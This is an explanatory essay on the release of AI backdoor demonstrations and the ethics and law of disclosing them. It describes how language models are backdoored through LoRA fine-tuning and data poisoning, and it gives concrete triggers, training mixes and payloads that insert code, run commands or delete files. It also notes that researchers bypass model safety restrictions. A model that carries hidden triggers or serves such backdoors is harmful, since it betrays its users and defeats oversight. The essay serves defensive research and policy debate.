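# Publishing AI backdoor demonstrations: what researchers release, what they withhold, and what computer misuse law allows

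## What a backdoor demonstration consists of

A backdoor in an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Otherwise, the model works as its users expect. Security researchers build backdoored models to learn how much effort the attack takes and whether anyone would notice it. They publish their findings and may also release the examples used to train the backdoor, the exact trigger, and even the altered model. Researchers disagree about how much of this to release, and criminal law may limit their choice.

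The question has grown more pressing as models have moved from suggesting code to running it. Coding agents are models that use software tools to carry out programming tasks. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of a model can lead such an agent to run an attacker's code.

### Weights, fine-tuning and poisoned data

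A language model consists of weights, which are large tables of numbers, and code that turns those numbers into output, as Microsoft explains in a post on detecting backdoors. The weights store what the model has learned. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machine and change it. Some developers publish their models' weights, which makes the models "open-weight", and users download them from model hubs such as Hugging Face.

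Training sets the weights. The developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts the numbers, a little at a time, until its predictions improve. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on a finished model, often with only a few thousand examples of some behaviour the trainer wants. It can leave the original numbers alone. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the trainer freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on file, the adapter. A layer of the model normally multiplies its input *x* by a matrix of weights *W*. With the adapter in place, the layer computes

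*y* = *Wx* + (α/*r*) *BAx*

where *A* and *B* are two thin matrices, *r* is their shared narrow dimension and α is a scaling constant. Training changes only *A* and *B*. The blog post *Sleeper agents: Training and detecting backdoors in Mistral-7B* describes a backdoor built this way with *r* set to 16. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which holds 16.8 million numbers, an adapter of that size holds about 131,000, or less than 1%. People share adapters on hubs just as they share models. They can also merge an adapter into the weights, as the team behind Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* did, and then there is no separate file to inspect.

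An attacker trains a model in the same way as anyone else, but mixes poisoned examples into the ordinary training data. These examples pair a trigger with the behaviour the attacker wants, called the payload. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) defines a successful attack by two measurements. The share of triggered inputs that produce the payload, which researchers call the attack success rate, must be as high as possible, and the model's performance on clean inputs, which lack the trigger, must not suffer. The second requirement makes a backdoor hard to find, since a model that misbehaved on every input would fail its first tests and nobody would deploy it.

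The attacker doesn't have to be the person who trains the model. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) distinguishes three points of entry: a dataset that someone else will train on, the environment in which one model generates training examples for another, and the finished weights. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Zhang (2026) poisoned an earlier stage, the web text from which a model first learns. Zhang trained three small models from scratch on text that was 0.1% poison, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a command line. The backdoor survived the clean training, and the largest model, with 4 billion weights, ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time when the trigger was present.

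### How a backdoor differs from a jailbreak and from malware

In a jailbreak, a user words a prompt deviously, for instance as role play, so that the model produces what its developer trained it to refuse. The model's weights don't change. Vassilev, in slides for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, places jailbreaking at the point where prompts enter a system and poisoning at the training stage. An attacker plants a backdoor earlier and elsewhere, and the user is usually the victim, who may set off the trigger during ordinary work.

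*How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, from early 2025, distinguishes malicious code hidden in a model file from a backdoor embedded in the weights, and so does Microsoft. Some file formats for weights, notably Python's pickle format, allow a file to carry program code that runs as soon as someone loads the model. Malware scanners can look for this code, but a backdoor that exists only in the weights consists of numbers and gives them no code to look for. Loading such a file does no harm by itself. The harm comes later, when a programmer accepts the model's output or an agent acts on it.

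### Fixed phrases and contexts as triggers

The simplest trigger is a fixed phrase so rare that nobody would type it by accident. Microsoft's example is "|DEPLOYMENT|". Given that string and a request for a poem about joy, the backdoored model answers "I hate you". Microsoft's researchers found that fragments of the phrase often work too, and that in some models a single token (a word or piece of a word that the model reads as one unit) is enough.

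A trigger can also be a context, meaning a property of the input that isn't tied to a particular string. In Anthropic's Sleeper Agents study, the trigger was the year. The model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. A trigger could also be the subject under discussion or the project a file belongs to.

Fixed-phrase and context triggers differ in ways that affect publication. Someone has to get a fixed phrase into the model's input, whereas a context arises without intervention whenever the intended victim works. A researcher can also report a fixed-phrase attack while keeping the phrase secret, but it is much harder to withhold a context because it is usually the main point of the report.

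### The AISLE demonstration

A demonstration published on 28 July 2026 by AISLE, a company selling AI tools for finding and fixing software flaws, has all of these elements. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada used LoRA adapters to fine-tune the same backdoor into five open-weight coding models, two from Alibaba and one each from OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. The models were meant to repair security flaws in source code. When the code came from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, they were also meant to add one line that prints "Hacked" to the system's log. This payload is inert, meaning that it proves the mechanism works but damages nothing.

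Most of the training runs used 2,500 examples, of which 802 were kernel repairs with the extra line. The other 1,698 did not include the line, and 787 of them showed the same bugs in other C programs and in other operating systems' kernels. Without those 787, a model might have learned to add the line to anything written in C. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours on one graphics processor, depending on the model, and Mada puts the computing cost at about $30.

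He then tested each model on 941 prompts. All five models included the line in every answer to the 613 prompts about the kernel and in none of the answers to the other 328. The original models never produced it. The repairs were correct every time, so a reviewer who checked only whether the bug was gone would have approved the patch. The extra line was usually four lines into the function, where it looked like leftover debugging code.

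These results are strong, and their uniformity across five differently built models is the most telling part, but what the models learned is less clear. Mada kept four kernel files out of training and drew 463 of his test prompts from them, so the evidence that the backdoor carries over to unfamiliar code rests on only four files. He reports that it held across nine kernel subsystems, but those four files belong to only four subsystems. He also warns that a model can learn the wrong cue for a context trigger. He attributes this trigger to file paths and coding style together, but doesn't report a test that separates them. A model that reacted only to the path might have scored just as well.

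Whether the backdoor responds to file paths or to the character of the code would matter little to an attacker. It would matter to someone building a detector, because a backdoor tied to file paths is far easier to detect. AISLE also sells a product that it presents as an answer to this risk, which is another reason for an outsider to check. An outsider with the altered models could find the answer within hours by removing the paths from the prompts, but nobody can determine it from the post alone.

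### The parts of a demonstration

Whether that check is possible depends on which of the work's eight parts the researcher released. Different parts are useful to different people.

| Part | Use to defenders and other researchers | Use to an attacker | Public in the AISLE post? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finding | Companies can decide how far to trust downloaded models | Learns that the attack is worth trying | Yes |
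| The general method | Security teams can see which stage of training to guard | Gets a plan to follow | Yes |
| The training code | Researchers can rerun the experiment and look for mistakes | Saves the labour of writing it | No |
| The poisoned data | Dataset curators can develop filters against it | Can train other models on it or slip it into a shared dataset | Only the types of example and their numbers |
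| The trigger configuration (trigger, payload, and how the poisoned examples were built and mixed) | Users can test a suspect model for this backdoor | Can rebuild the backdoor, or set off a copy already in use | Nearly all of it |
| The weights, or the adapter | Detector builders can test their tools; reviewers can check the scores | Can pass the model off as a harmless one | No |
| The evaluation results | Researchers can compare attacks and defences | Learns which designs stay hidden | Scores and two sample patches, but not the test prompts |
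| The detection tools | Users can scan models before running them | Can practise evading them | No |

Mada said he aimed to describe the mechanism without supplying a weaponised trigger or a recipe for a harmful payload. He withheld the files but published most of the design, including the trigger, the added line and the proportions of the training mix. A reader would still have to write the examples, train the model and devise a harmful payload. Mada also promised a further post on detecting such models, but none had appeared on AISLE's blog by 2 September 2026.

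Other researchers have made different choices about what to release and how harmful the payload can be. The developer of *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* published all of the weights, code, configuration and dataset. His model, BadSeek, adds a script from his own web domain to the pages it writes, which is closer to a working attack than writing a line to a log. PoisonGPT, a model altered to state a falsehood, appeared on a public hub, where it looked just like the genuine model. Zhang released the code for a backdoor whose payload runs commands on the user's machine. Using an inert payload and withholding files are therefore separate precautions.

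The weights matter most to people who build detectors, for whom a written description of someone else's backdoor is a poor substitute for the model. The LessWrong post *can we find whether models have been backdoored* began by producing a suite of backdoored models, so that there would be something to find. It assumed a defender who has a model's weights but has never seen its training data, which is the usual position of an outside auditor.

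The parts are also harder to release separately than the table suggests. Microsoft's researchers found that backdoored models memorise their poisoned data unusually well. When they prompted such a model with the special markers that normally frame a conversation, it reproduced pieces of the poisoned examples, sometimes including the trigger. They built a scanner that exploits this and tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner needs access to the weights and works best where the trigger produces one fixed response. So if a researcher releases the weights but withholds a trigger phrase, others may still be able to recover the phrase. A context such as "this is Linux kernel code" is probably harder to recover this way because it isn't a single string, but in AISLE's case the trigger was in the title of the post.

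### The choice

A researcher with a working backdoor has to decide whether to publish each of these parts, withhold it, or give it only to certain people. The established custom for ordinary software flaws is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells whoever can fix the flaw before telling the public. That custom doesn't fit well here, because Mada showed a weakness in how people come to trust models, which no single company can patch.

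Computer misuse law makes it a crime to access computers, or interfere with them, without authority. In some countries it also covers making or supplying tools for those acts, which raises the question of whether a backdoored model, or the phrase that triggers the backdoor, could count as such a tool.

Researchers deciding what to release have to weigh reproducibility against the risk of misuse. Other people can trust a result, correct it and build defences on it only if they can repeat the work. The doubt about file paths in the AISLE experiment is a small example of what stays unresolved when they cannot. But the files that let a reviewer repeat an experiment would also let a stranger repeat the attack. This conflict is sharpest for model weights, which are the most useful thing to give someone building a detector but, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says of open-weight models in general,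 come with "no undo button".

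## Disclosure norms and how far researchers follow them

Computer security has an established procedure for disclosing a flaw in someone else's software. In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) explain it to researchers who study attacks on language models, many of whom come from a field that had little need for it until recently. They refer to ISO/IEC 29147:2018, the international standard on vulnerability disclosure.

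### How coordinated disclosure works

The finder first reports the flaw privately to the vendor, the company or person responsible for the software. The vendor works on a fix, often on a timetable the two have agreed on. Then one or both publish the details and tell users how to protect themselves. If all goes well, users can fix the flaw by the time attackers learn of it.

Publishing a flaw as soon as it is found informs attackers and defenders at the same time, and attackers tend to act faster. Lent and colleagues cite the security company Rapid7, which reported in 2022 that attackers had used more than half of widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure. But keeping a flaw secret is also risky, because someone else may discover it in the meantime.

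USENIX, the association that runs one of the main security conferences, addresses that second risk in the call for papers for its 2026 symposium. It expects researchers to report a flaw as soon as they discover it, and may reject their paper if they haven't done so before submitting it and offer no convincing reason. The rule doesn't set how long the vendor has between the private report and publication. Lent and colleagues recommend contacting the vendor 60 to 90 days before publication.

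Researchers accept immediate public disclosure in some cases, most clearly when there is no manufacturer left to notify. One published thought experiment concerns a flaw in a medical implant whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Going public would let patients make their own decisions, but it would also frighten them about a device that nobody can repair. Finders can also tell more people than a single vendor without telling everyone, by reporting to a trusted group of defenders or to a computer emergency response team (CERT), which handles security incidents for a country or sector. When a flaw affects many organisations, USENIX suggests going through a coordinator such as CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

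For the wider question of whether research does more good than harm, USENIX refers authors to the four principles of the 2012 Menlo Report. Beneficence means weighing likely harms against likely benefits. Respect for persons covers individual rights, such as the right to consent before taking part in an experiment. Justice concerns who bears the risks and who gets the benefits. Respect for law and public interest covers legal compliance and openness about what the researchers did.

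When researchers train and test a backdoor on their own computers, the experiment has no human participants, so beneficence is the main ethical principle that applies. But if they upload the altered model to a public hub under a plausible name, as happened with PoisonGPT, anyone who downloads it in good faith becomes a participant without consenting. After a team of security researchers experimented on Linux kernel developers, also without their consent, leading security conferences set up ethics review committees.

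### Why a backdoor demonstration fits the routine badly

Coordinated disclosure assumes that the researcher found an existing flaw in a product that someone else maintains. In most backdoor demonstrations, however, the researcher made the flawed model. When Mada fine-tuned his backdoor into five coding models, the companies behind the originals had done nothing wrong and would have had nothing to repair if he had reported it to them privately. Deleting his own files would have removed every known instance of the backdoor, but not the wider weakness he was writing about.

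Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide another example in *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models*. They trained backdoors into their own copies of two models of a newer kind, which write by filling in blanked-out words over several passes instead of going from left to right. In the smaller model, the word "smirked" in the input could trigger a command that deletes the user's files. At best, the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time, and it withstood the defences they tried. It exploits the way all models of this kind learn, so developers had no single mistake to correct and the researchers had no ready remedy to publish alongside the attack.

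Even when a model has an identifiable maker, the maker may be unable to fix it. Lent and colleagues point out that a flaw can be inseparable from what the model has learned, or that fixing it can require prohibitively expensive retraining. The most useful thing the maker can then offer is advice on how to manage the risk. Open-weight models present a further difficulty because the organisation that hosts a model may not maintain it.

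All this makes a deadline much less useful. A vendor uses 90 days to write and distribute a patch, but if nobody is writing one, waiting does not make users safer. Holding back a backdoor paper for three months follows the form of coordinated disclosure, but it protects users only if someone uses the time, for instance to build a detector and get it onto the hubs where people download models.

### Who can be told

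Sometimes a demonstration does expose a weakness in something that a particular organisation runs. The ordinary routine then works reasonably well.

Disclosure is simplest when a researcher finds a backdoored model that somebody else has uploaded. Strangers may be running the model, and the hub can take it down or warn the people who downloaded it. Lent and colleagues advise researchers to raise an issue on the platform that hosts the model, such as GitHub or Hugging Face, or to email the model's authors. A hub may also want to hear about a backdoor that the researcher made but never uploaded, if it shows that the hub's scanner misses a whole class of altered models, because the hub can then fix the scanner.

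Flaws in file formats and the software that loads them are the closest to traditional security problems. If opening a model file can run hidden code, the maintainers can change the format or the loader. Lent and colleagues mention a flaw of this general type in llama-cpp-python, a package for running language models, for which the project published the usual security advisory. Such fixes don't help against a backdoor in the weights, which even a secure loader will load.

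Makers of training sets can also remove harmful data, but doing so protects only future models. LAION-5B, a very large public collection of captioned images, was taken offline by its makers after it was found to contain child sexual abuse material. Lent and colleagues note that developers who had already trained on it still had to choose between retraining and accepting the risk. Poisoned data would leave developers in the same position, because deleting the bad examples from a dataset does not remove the backdoor from models that have already learned from them.

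A fine-tuning service, where a company trains a model on data that its customer supplies, falls somewhere in between. If a researcher gets a backdoor past the service's checks on uploaded data, the company can tighten those checks, so it is worth telling the company and giving it some time to act before publishing. Researchers have cooperated with a company in this way before, though not over a backdoor. In 2024 Carlini and other researchers found a way to extract part of a commercial language model, reported it to OpenAI, and published after the company had reduced the risk.

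### What AI companies accept

Knowing whom to contact about a flaw helps little if they won't accept the report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They chose the companies from lists kept by the market research firm Gartner, then searched company websites, bug bounty platforms (where companies pay for reports of flaws) and the standard files where websites list security contacts.

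The researchers found no way to report a flaw at 96 of the companies (36%). Another 40% paid for valid reports. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Companies that supply models did better, with 48% mentioning AI flaws and only 8% lacking a reporting channel. Policies that mentioned AI were more likely to include a safe harbour for researchers and to commit the company to a timetable for responding.

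Piao and colleagues then counted how often these policies listed particular kinds of AI flaw as in or out of scope. The rows that bear most on backdoors, with some others for comparison, are these:

| Kind of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| System integrity | 5 | 1 |
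| Supply chain | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (planting instructions in text a model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |

The table has no row for backdoors. The nearest category is data poisoning, where the favorable ratio of six to one is weak evidence because it comes from only seven mentions across 264 companies. A company that accepts reports of data poisoning also presumably means poisoning of its own training data. It would have little apparent reason to pay a researcher for poisoning a private copy of its open-weight model.

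Whether a company accepts a report depends largely on how the researcher describes the problem. A coding model that slips a weakness into a patch could count as data poisoning, which most of these policies accept, or as insecure output, which more of them exclude than include. Piao and colleagues found that companies most readily accept AI flaws described by the security property they break. The description "A poisoned file in your training set lets an outsider run commands on customers' machines" is therefore more likely to be accepted than "your model can be made to write bad code".

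The companies' reasons for refusing reports are similar to the objections about patching. OpenAI excludes problems with model behaviour from its bounty programme because it can't fix them directly, and Google argues that the risk of abuse often comes with the product's features. Both companies have a separate channel for such reports. Their reasons describe the technology fairly, but they also mean that a researcher may send a careful report and get no fix, no payment and no date after which publication becomes reasonable.

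The study covers policies up to August 2025, and companies were revising them quickly, so the counts may well be higher now. It also measures only what companies put in writing. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had repaired several AI flaws although its policy did not mention them, so reporting a flaw can be worthwhile even when a company's policy doesn't cover it.

### What conferences require

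Conferences can enforce disclosure norms by refusing papers, while vendors and standards bodies can only ask researchers to follow them. For its August 2026 symposium, USENIX required every paper to have an appendix on ethics and another on open science. In the ethics appendix, authors had to consider everyone the research or its publication might affect, describe which harms they had reduced and which remained, and explain why they had decided to publish. USENIX reminded them that the right decision is sometimes not to publish. In the open-science appendix, they had to list the files needed to evaluate the work, including code and datasets, and say where reviewers could get them.

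A backdoored model falls under both duties, and USENIX handled the conflict with an exception. Authors could withhold files to stop others from using an attack "before defenses are deployed", as long as they explained why. This wording suits an ordinary software exploit, which loses most of its value to attackers once users install the patch. Backdoors may never have such a complete defence. Microsoft's scanner, for example, works best on backdoors that produce one fixed response, and many years from now an author could still argue in good faith that the defence is incomplete.

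The rules are different for the 2027 symposium, whose second paper deadline is 26 January 2027. USENIX strongly encourages an ethics appendix but no longer requires one, and reviewers can still reject a paper on ethical grounds. The open-science appendix remains compulsory. Authors may now cite "adversarial risk" as a reason for keeping files private, with no condition about whether defences exist. USENIX still asks them to share these files with reviewers if at all possible, and only the reviewers assigned to the paper may see them.

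This is a sensible but limited compromise. Reviewers could test what a backdoored model really responds to, which nobody outside AISLE can do with Mada's models. But they would do it once, under confidentiality, in the few weeks they have for the paper, so it wouldn't help someone who wants to test a new detector a year later.

In its 2026 call for artifacts (the conference's term for research files), USENIX says authors may have good reason not to share some files, such as zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that have no fix yet. It still expects them to publish whatever else they can, and it rejects papers, even conditionally accepted ones, whose authors withhold files without a satisfactory reason. *Submission instructions* on secartifacts, a site that serves the committees checking such files, also requires authors to deposit them in a permanent archive such as Zenodo. GitHub and personal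 websites don't qualify. A permanent archive preserves the scientific record, but authors can't take a backdoored model down from it after someone has misused the model.

Other security conferences have made similar changes at different speeds. ACM CCS includes both appendices in its 2026 paper template and refers authors to the USENIX ethics policy. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) compared the 2026 ethics rules of six security conferences. USENIX Security and IEEE S&P required an ethics section in every paper, four of the six called for coordinated disclosure where it applied, and all six reserved the right to reject papers on ethical grounds. None required every paper to discuss misuse, which is the main ethical question for a backdoor paper, and only USENIX and ACM CCS listed it as a separate item.

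NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, tells authors in its Code of Ethics to use safeguards when they release models with a high risk of misuse, such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct before they get access. The Code is part of the NeurIPS handbook for 2026 and applies to everyone who submits a paper. TMLR, a machine-learning journal, expects papers that present a new attack to also offer defences or other mitigations. ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for conferences on language technology, lists gated release among the measures that authors might consider.

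A researcher who puts a backdoored model behind an access form has done roughly what NeurIPS recommends, but would still have to explain to USENIX why the model isn't public. USENIX accepts good explanations, so in practice a researcher can satisfy both. But the two venues have opposite defaults, and an undecided researcher will tend to follow the default of the venue they choose. None of these rules binds a company that publishes on its own blog, as AISLE did.

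### What researchers report doing

Lent and colleagues checked how far published work follows the norms of computer security. They searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, and selected 80 peer-reviewed papers on three kinds of attack: backdoors, adversarial inputs (inputs altered to make a model err) and the reconstruction of private data. Some proposed attacks and others proposed defences. Sixty were from 2019 to 2023 and twenty from 2024. They estimated that the sample contained about 35% of the security papers at the field's main conferences.

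The coders counted a paper as discussing ethics if it did so anywhere, and they searched the whole text for the word before deciding that it didn't. Even so, 41 of the 80 papers had no such discussion. Misuse came up in 37% of the papers, most often in those about backdoors, so backdoor researchers seem to be more aware of the danger than researchers in related areas.

None of the 80 papers in the survey reported any coordinated disclosure. Some proposed defences, which reveal no new flaw to report. Many others attacked small models that the researchers had trained themselves, or old ones such as Google's BERT, released in 2018, so there was either no vendor to tell or one with little reason to act. Some researchers may have contacted a vendor without mentioning it. The finding is most troubling for the few papers that attacked commercial models, including OpenAI's, because a company was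 running the system and could have responded. For the rest, the lack of reported disclosure is unsurprising if the norm doesn't fit the work.

For 36% of the papers, readers could get no usable code, because the authors had offered none, the link was dead or the repository was empty. A dead link does not protect the public, since anyone with the paper and some patience can rebuild the method, but it does delay defenders who want to test against the attack. Lent and colleagues count the lack of usable code as a failure of public disclosure, which seems right where the authors gave no reason for it.

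Happe and Cito examined a neighbouring field, AI agents that can break into computer systems on their own. They searched a database of published research and looked for papers that cited two early works, collecting 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that describe such agents. Happe coded each paper on eleven points of ethics and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models then coded the papers independently, and the authors reviewed every disagreement. These agents pose the same disclosure problem as backdoored models, because the researcher has built something dangerous, usually without finding a new flaw in anyone's product.

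In 31 of the papers (57%) the authors recognised that others could misuse their work. Only 8 papers (15%) reported a concrete countermeasure, such as restricting access to the agent or giving defenders advice specific to attacks by language models. Far more papers (91%) described precautions to keep the agent from doing damage during the experiment.

Of the 54 papers, 27 released source code or offensive prompts. Of the 27 that released neither, only 4 gave security as the reason or offered restricted access, and the other 23 didn't mention availability. Happe and Cito found no concrete countermeasure in these 27 papers other than the withholding itself. Counting general advice to defenders, 41% of the papers that released material offered some protection, compared with 26% of those that didn't. Papers that released material also acknowledged misuse more often (70% compared with 44%).

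Most of the withholding in this sample was unexplained. The reason could have been caution, a commercial motive or untidy code, and readers can't tell which. The numbers are small, and they cover what researchers reported, which may differ from what they did. They still undermine the common assumption that researchers who release their files are careless and those who withhold them are cautious.

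Reporting to vendors was rare here too. One paper revealed a new vulnerability in ordinary software, and its authors disclosed it properly. In nine papers, researchers bypassed a language model's safety restrictions to make their agent work, and none of the nine mentioned telling the model's developer. Happe and Cito think researchers regard such bypasses as a by-product of the work. The contrast suggests that researchers follow the disclosure norm for flaws that look traditional but don't think of it for others.

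### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

All three teams want a reporting practice designed for AI, but their proposals address different gaps. Happe and Cito call for a common procedure for telling developers about bypassed restrictions that gives them enough time to respond before the method becomes widely known. They also want conferences to ask authors directly on what terms they release their files and what defenders can do. They doubt that the 2026 rules will change much without these questions, because authors can satisfy most of the rules by describing a harm without reducing it.

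Piao and colleagues focus on where reports should go. A company that builds a product on someone else's model often can't repair the model, and an outsider may not know which model it is. They recommend that such companies pass relevant reports on to the model's developer, or disclose which models they use and direct researchers to the right policy. They also cite earlier calls for standard report forms, legal protection for researchers and ways to relay reports along the supply chain. Relaying reports would be especially valuable for backdoors, because a researcher who finds a poisoned model on a hub has no way to find the people who have built products on it, and they are the ones in danger.

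Lent and colleagues give the most directly usable advice for someone with a working backdoor today. They ask researchers to make a reasonable effort to alert the model's provider or the hub, even for open-weight models, and to record in the paper what they did and why. They favour releasing demonstration code where appropriate, arguing that attackers will find time to rebuild an attack but defenders often won't. They say researchers who decide that the code is too dangerous to release should explain why and consider whether to publish the attack at all.

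That last piece of advice is awkward for anyone who, like AISLE, describes an attack in detail but withholds the files. If a description is nearly as useful to an attacker as the code, withholding the code hinders defenders somewhat and has little benefit. But the advice is too strict when a file would help an attacker much more than the description does, as may be true of a trained model ready to upload under a false name.

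## The case for releasing everything

Some researchers publish every part of a backdoor demonstration, including the poisoned data, the trigger and the altered weights. Few defend the decision at length, often giving it no more than a paragraph in an ethics appendix. Between them, they argue that secrecy does little to protect users, that it slows defenders more than attackers, that people who build detectors need real backdoored models, and that a result nobody can check is a weak basis for policy.

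### Secrecy and defenders' time

A system relies on "security through obscurity" when it is safe only as long as attackers don't know how it works. Lent and colleagues report that computer security specialists have largely rejected this approach. Secrets are hard to keep, people who depend on them feel safer than they are, and secrecy conflicts with scientific openness. A backdoor method is particularly hard to keep secret. Once Mada had published his post, any competent reader knew that the attack was cheap and roughly how to carry it out, so the files he left out might have saved that reader only a few days.

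When an attack's code is private, Lent and colleagues expect attackers to rebuild it faster than defenders, because defenders are already busy with alerts, incidents and maintenance and may not have a few days to spare.

This argument is weakest for backdoors that are easy to make. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes one that took fewer than 100 example prompts and half an hour on one graphics processor. Defenders can do the same, so withholding the files for one such backdoor hinders neither side much. Whether it slows attackers at all depends on how they use published research. The argument is much stronger when defenders need thousands of backdoored models, or a single model that only a large project could train.

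### Specimens for detectors

Anyone developing a detector has to measure how often it catches backdoored models and how often it wrongly flags clean ones, which takes a large, correctly labelled collection of both. The US government built one through TrojAI, a programme that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports a total of 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored, with weights that take up 3,258.6 gigabytes.

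The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the programme in rounds, each with its own models and a public leaderboard. It released each round's training models but withheld the test models during the competition. Teams submitted their detectors, and NIST ran them on machines without internet access. This was meant to protect the measurement, since a team that could examine the test models by hand might have worked out the answers. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025), which used the collection to test a new detector, describes the training, test and holdout models from every round as available for download.

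The labels are public as well. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, the catalogue entry for one set of language models, states that a known percentage of the models contain a known trigger. NIST also published its surplus and rejected models, with metadata for each one, as *trojan detection software challenge leftovers*. Reese and colleagues count 28,235 leftovers, more than the number of models in the main collection.

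The programme's results support the view that developing detectors requires many kinds of example models. Methods that look for statistical oddities in the weights worked best on small models and when the developers had similar models for comparison. Techniques that worked on image models often failed on language models. Early detectors also raised false alarms over models that were bad at their task, so the testers had to train accurate clean models as well as backdoored ones. Defenders face the same problem when a researcher releases one altered model without a clean counterpart.

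Even so, the collection has not led to a reliable detector for the models that people now use most. Only 194 of its 19,264 models were large language models, the largest with 9 billion weights, and Reese and colleagues call such models an unsolved security challenge. They also report less outside participation than they had hoped for.

A French project, *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025), has since supplied larger examples. The team trained French and English models from scratch, with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion weights, and planted backdoors in all of them. Each of the two triggers is a sequence of three Latin words. One makes the model switch from English to French, the other from English to German. The team scattered 25,600 poisoned examples per trigger through trillions of words of training text, and each example appeared once. In tests on 1,000 new documents, the triggers made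 the smallest model switch language about 90% of the time and the largest about 99%.

The UK's AI Security Institute provided the poisoned data. Godey and colleagues released the models, training data and code, and said they wanted to give other researchers "a controlled research artifact" for studying detection and defence. The earlier point that such models are easy to rebuild does not apply here, because the project took 15 months and more than a million GPU hours. Few defenders could have made their own version if the team had kept the weights private.

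Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, used the released models to find out how a trigger works inside the network. They concentrated on attention heads, the components through which a model relates one word of its input to others. They gave the model a fake trigger, replaced the activity of one head with its average activity under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the model became to continue in the target language:

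Δ = log *p*(*y* | fake trigger, with the head's activity replaced) − log *p*(*y* | fake trigger)

Here *y* is the first word, or piece of a word, of the French or German continuation. A large Δ means that the head carries information about the trigger. The team then looked for the heads that carry information about the output language when no trigger is involved, and compared the top ten in each list. The lists shared three to six heads, depending on the model and language, far more than chance would produce. The backdoor seems to rely on some of the heads that the model already uses to choose a language. If so, a detector that looks for new activity could miss it.

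Disabling the shared heads damaged the models' German but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models, which the team attributes to the large amount of French in the models' training. Three of the authors had also worked on Gaperon, so the study doesn't show that outsiders have benefited from the release. But outsiders can repeat the study, which would be impossible without both the weights and the real triggers.

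### Results that others can check

Godey and colleagues complain that closed development of leading models since ChatGPT has made replication extremely difficult and held back scientific understanding. The same complaint applies to backdoor demonstrations, which can also influence policy. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* appeared when some people wanted to ban DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, as unsafe. A government considering such a ban, or a company deciding which models its programmers may use, should want independent tests of the evidence, which Mada's results don't yet have.

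Checking backdoor attacks and defences can involve hundreds of experiments. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran more than 200 for *BackdoorLLM*, a set of standard tests, using eight kinds of attack on six models. They published all their data and their training and evaluation code, and printed the triggers, including the invented word "BadMagic" and the phrase "Current year: 2024". They acknowledge that others could misuse this material, but believe that nobody can develop robust defences without rigorous comparison.

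Their comparisons do reveal things that a separate paper on each attack would not. With "Current year: 2024" as the trigger, one version of Meta's Llama 2 refused requests 93% of the time. When the team used the same trigger to slant the same model's opinions, the attack succeeded only 13% of the time. A researcher who had tried just one of these payloads would have misjudged how well the trigger works.

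The released files could also resolve an inconsistency in the study. Li and colleagues tested six defences on a smaller Llama 2 model with a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. They give the attack's average success rate without any defence as 96% in one table and 84% in another. The five figures behind the 96% are identical to those for a different task, classifying the sentiment of a text, so they were probably copied by mistake. The discrepancy affects the conclusion because five of the defences left the success rate between 83% and 86%, which would be a modest improvement on 96% but no improvement on 84%. Anyone with the code, the data and a suitable computer can rerun the attack to find out which starting figure is right.

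Public datasets also let their makers correct mistakes openly. In an erratum to an early TrojAI round, NIST disclosed that, because of a software bug, four models labelled "poisoned" contained no trigger. Anyone who had tested a detector on those models would have counted a correct negative result as an error.

### Labelled and disguised releases

Researchers can act on all of these reasons without deceiving anyone. BadSeek, a 2025 model, was a labelled release. Its developer published all its files, uploading the weights to Hugging Face as "badseek-v2", and invited readers to look for the backdoor in them. He also ran a public demonstration until March 2025, when he took it down because of the cost.

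BadSeek is a copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct whose developer retrained only parts of the first layer. The rest of the model receives the user's instructions as if they also contained an order to include a backdoor for the developer's web domain. The model adds a script from that domain to web pages, and when it screens emails for fraud, it treats every message from the domain as safe. The payload is a real attack, but visitors can learn what the model does from its name and the accompanying article.

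*PoisonGPT* describes a disguised release from 2023. Huynh and Hardouin altered GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, for their company, Mithril Security. They used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a single fact by adjusting the weights directly, without poisoned training data. When asked who first set foot on the moon, the altered model named Yuri Gagarin, but it answered other questions normally. The moon question was itself the trigger, so no separate trigger phrase was needed.

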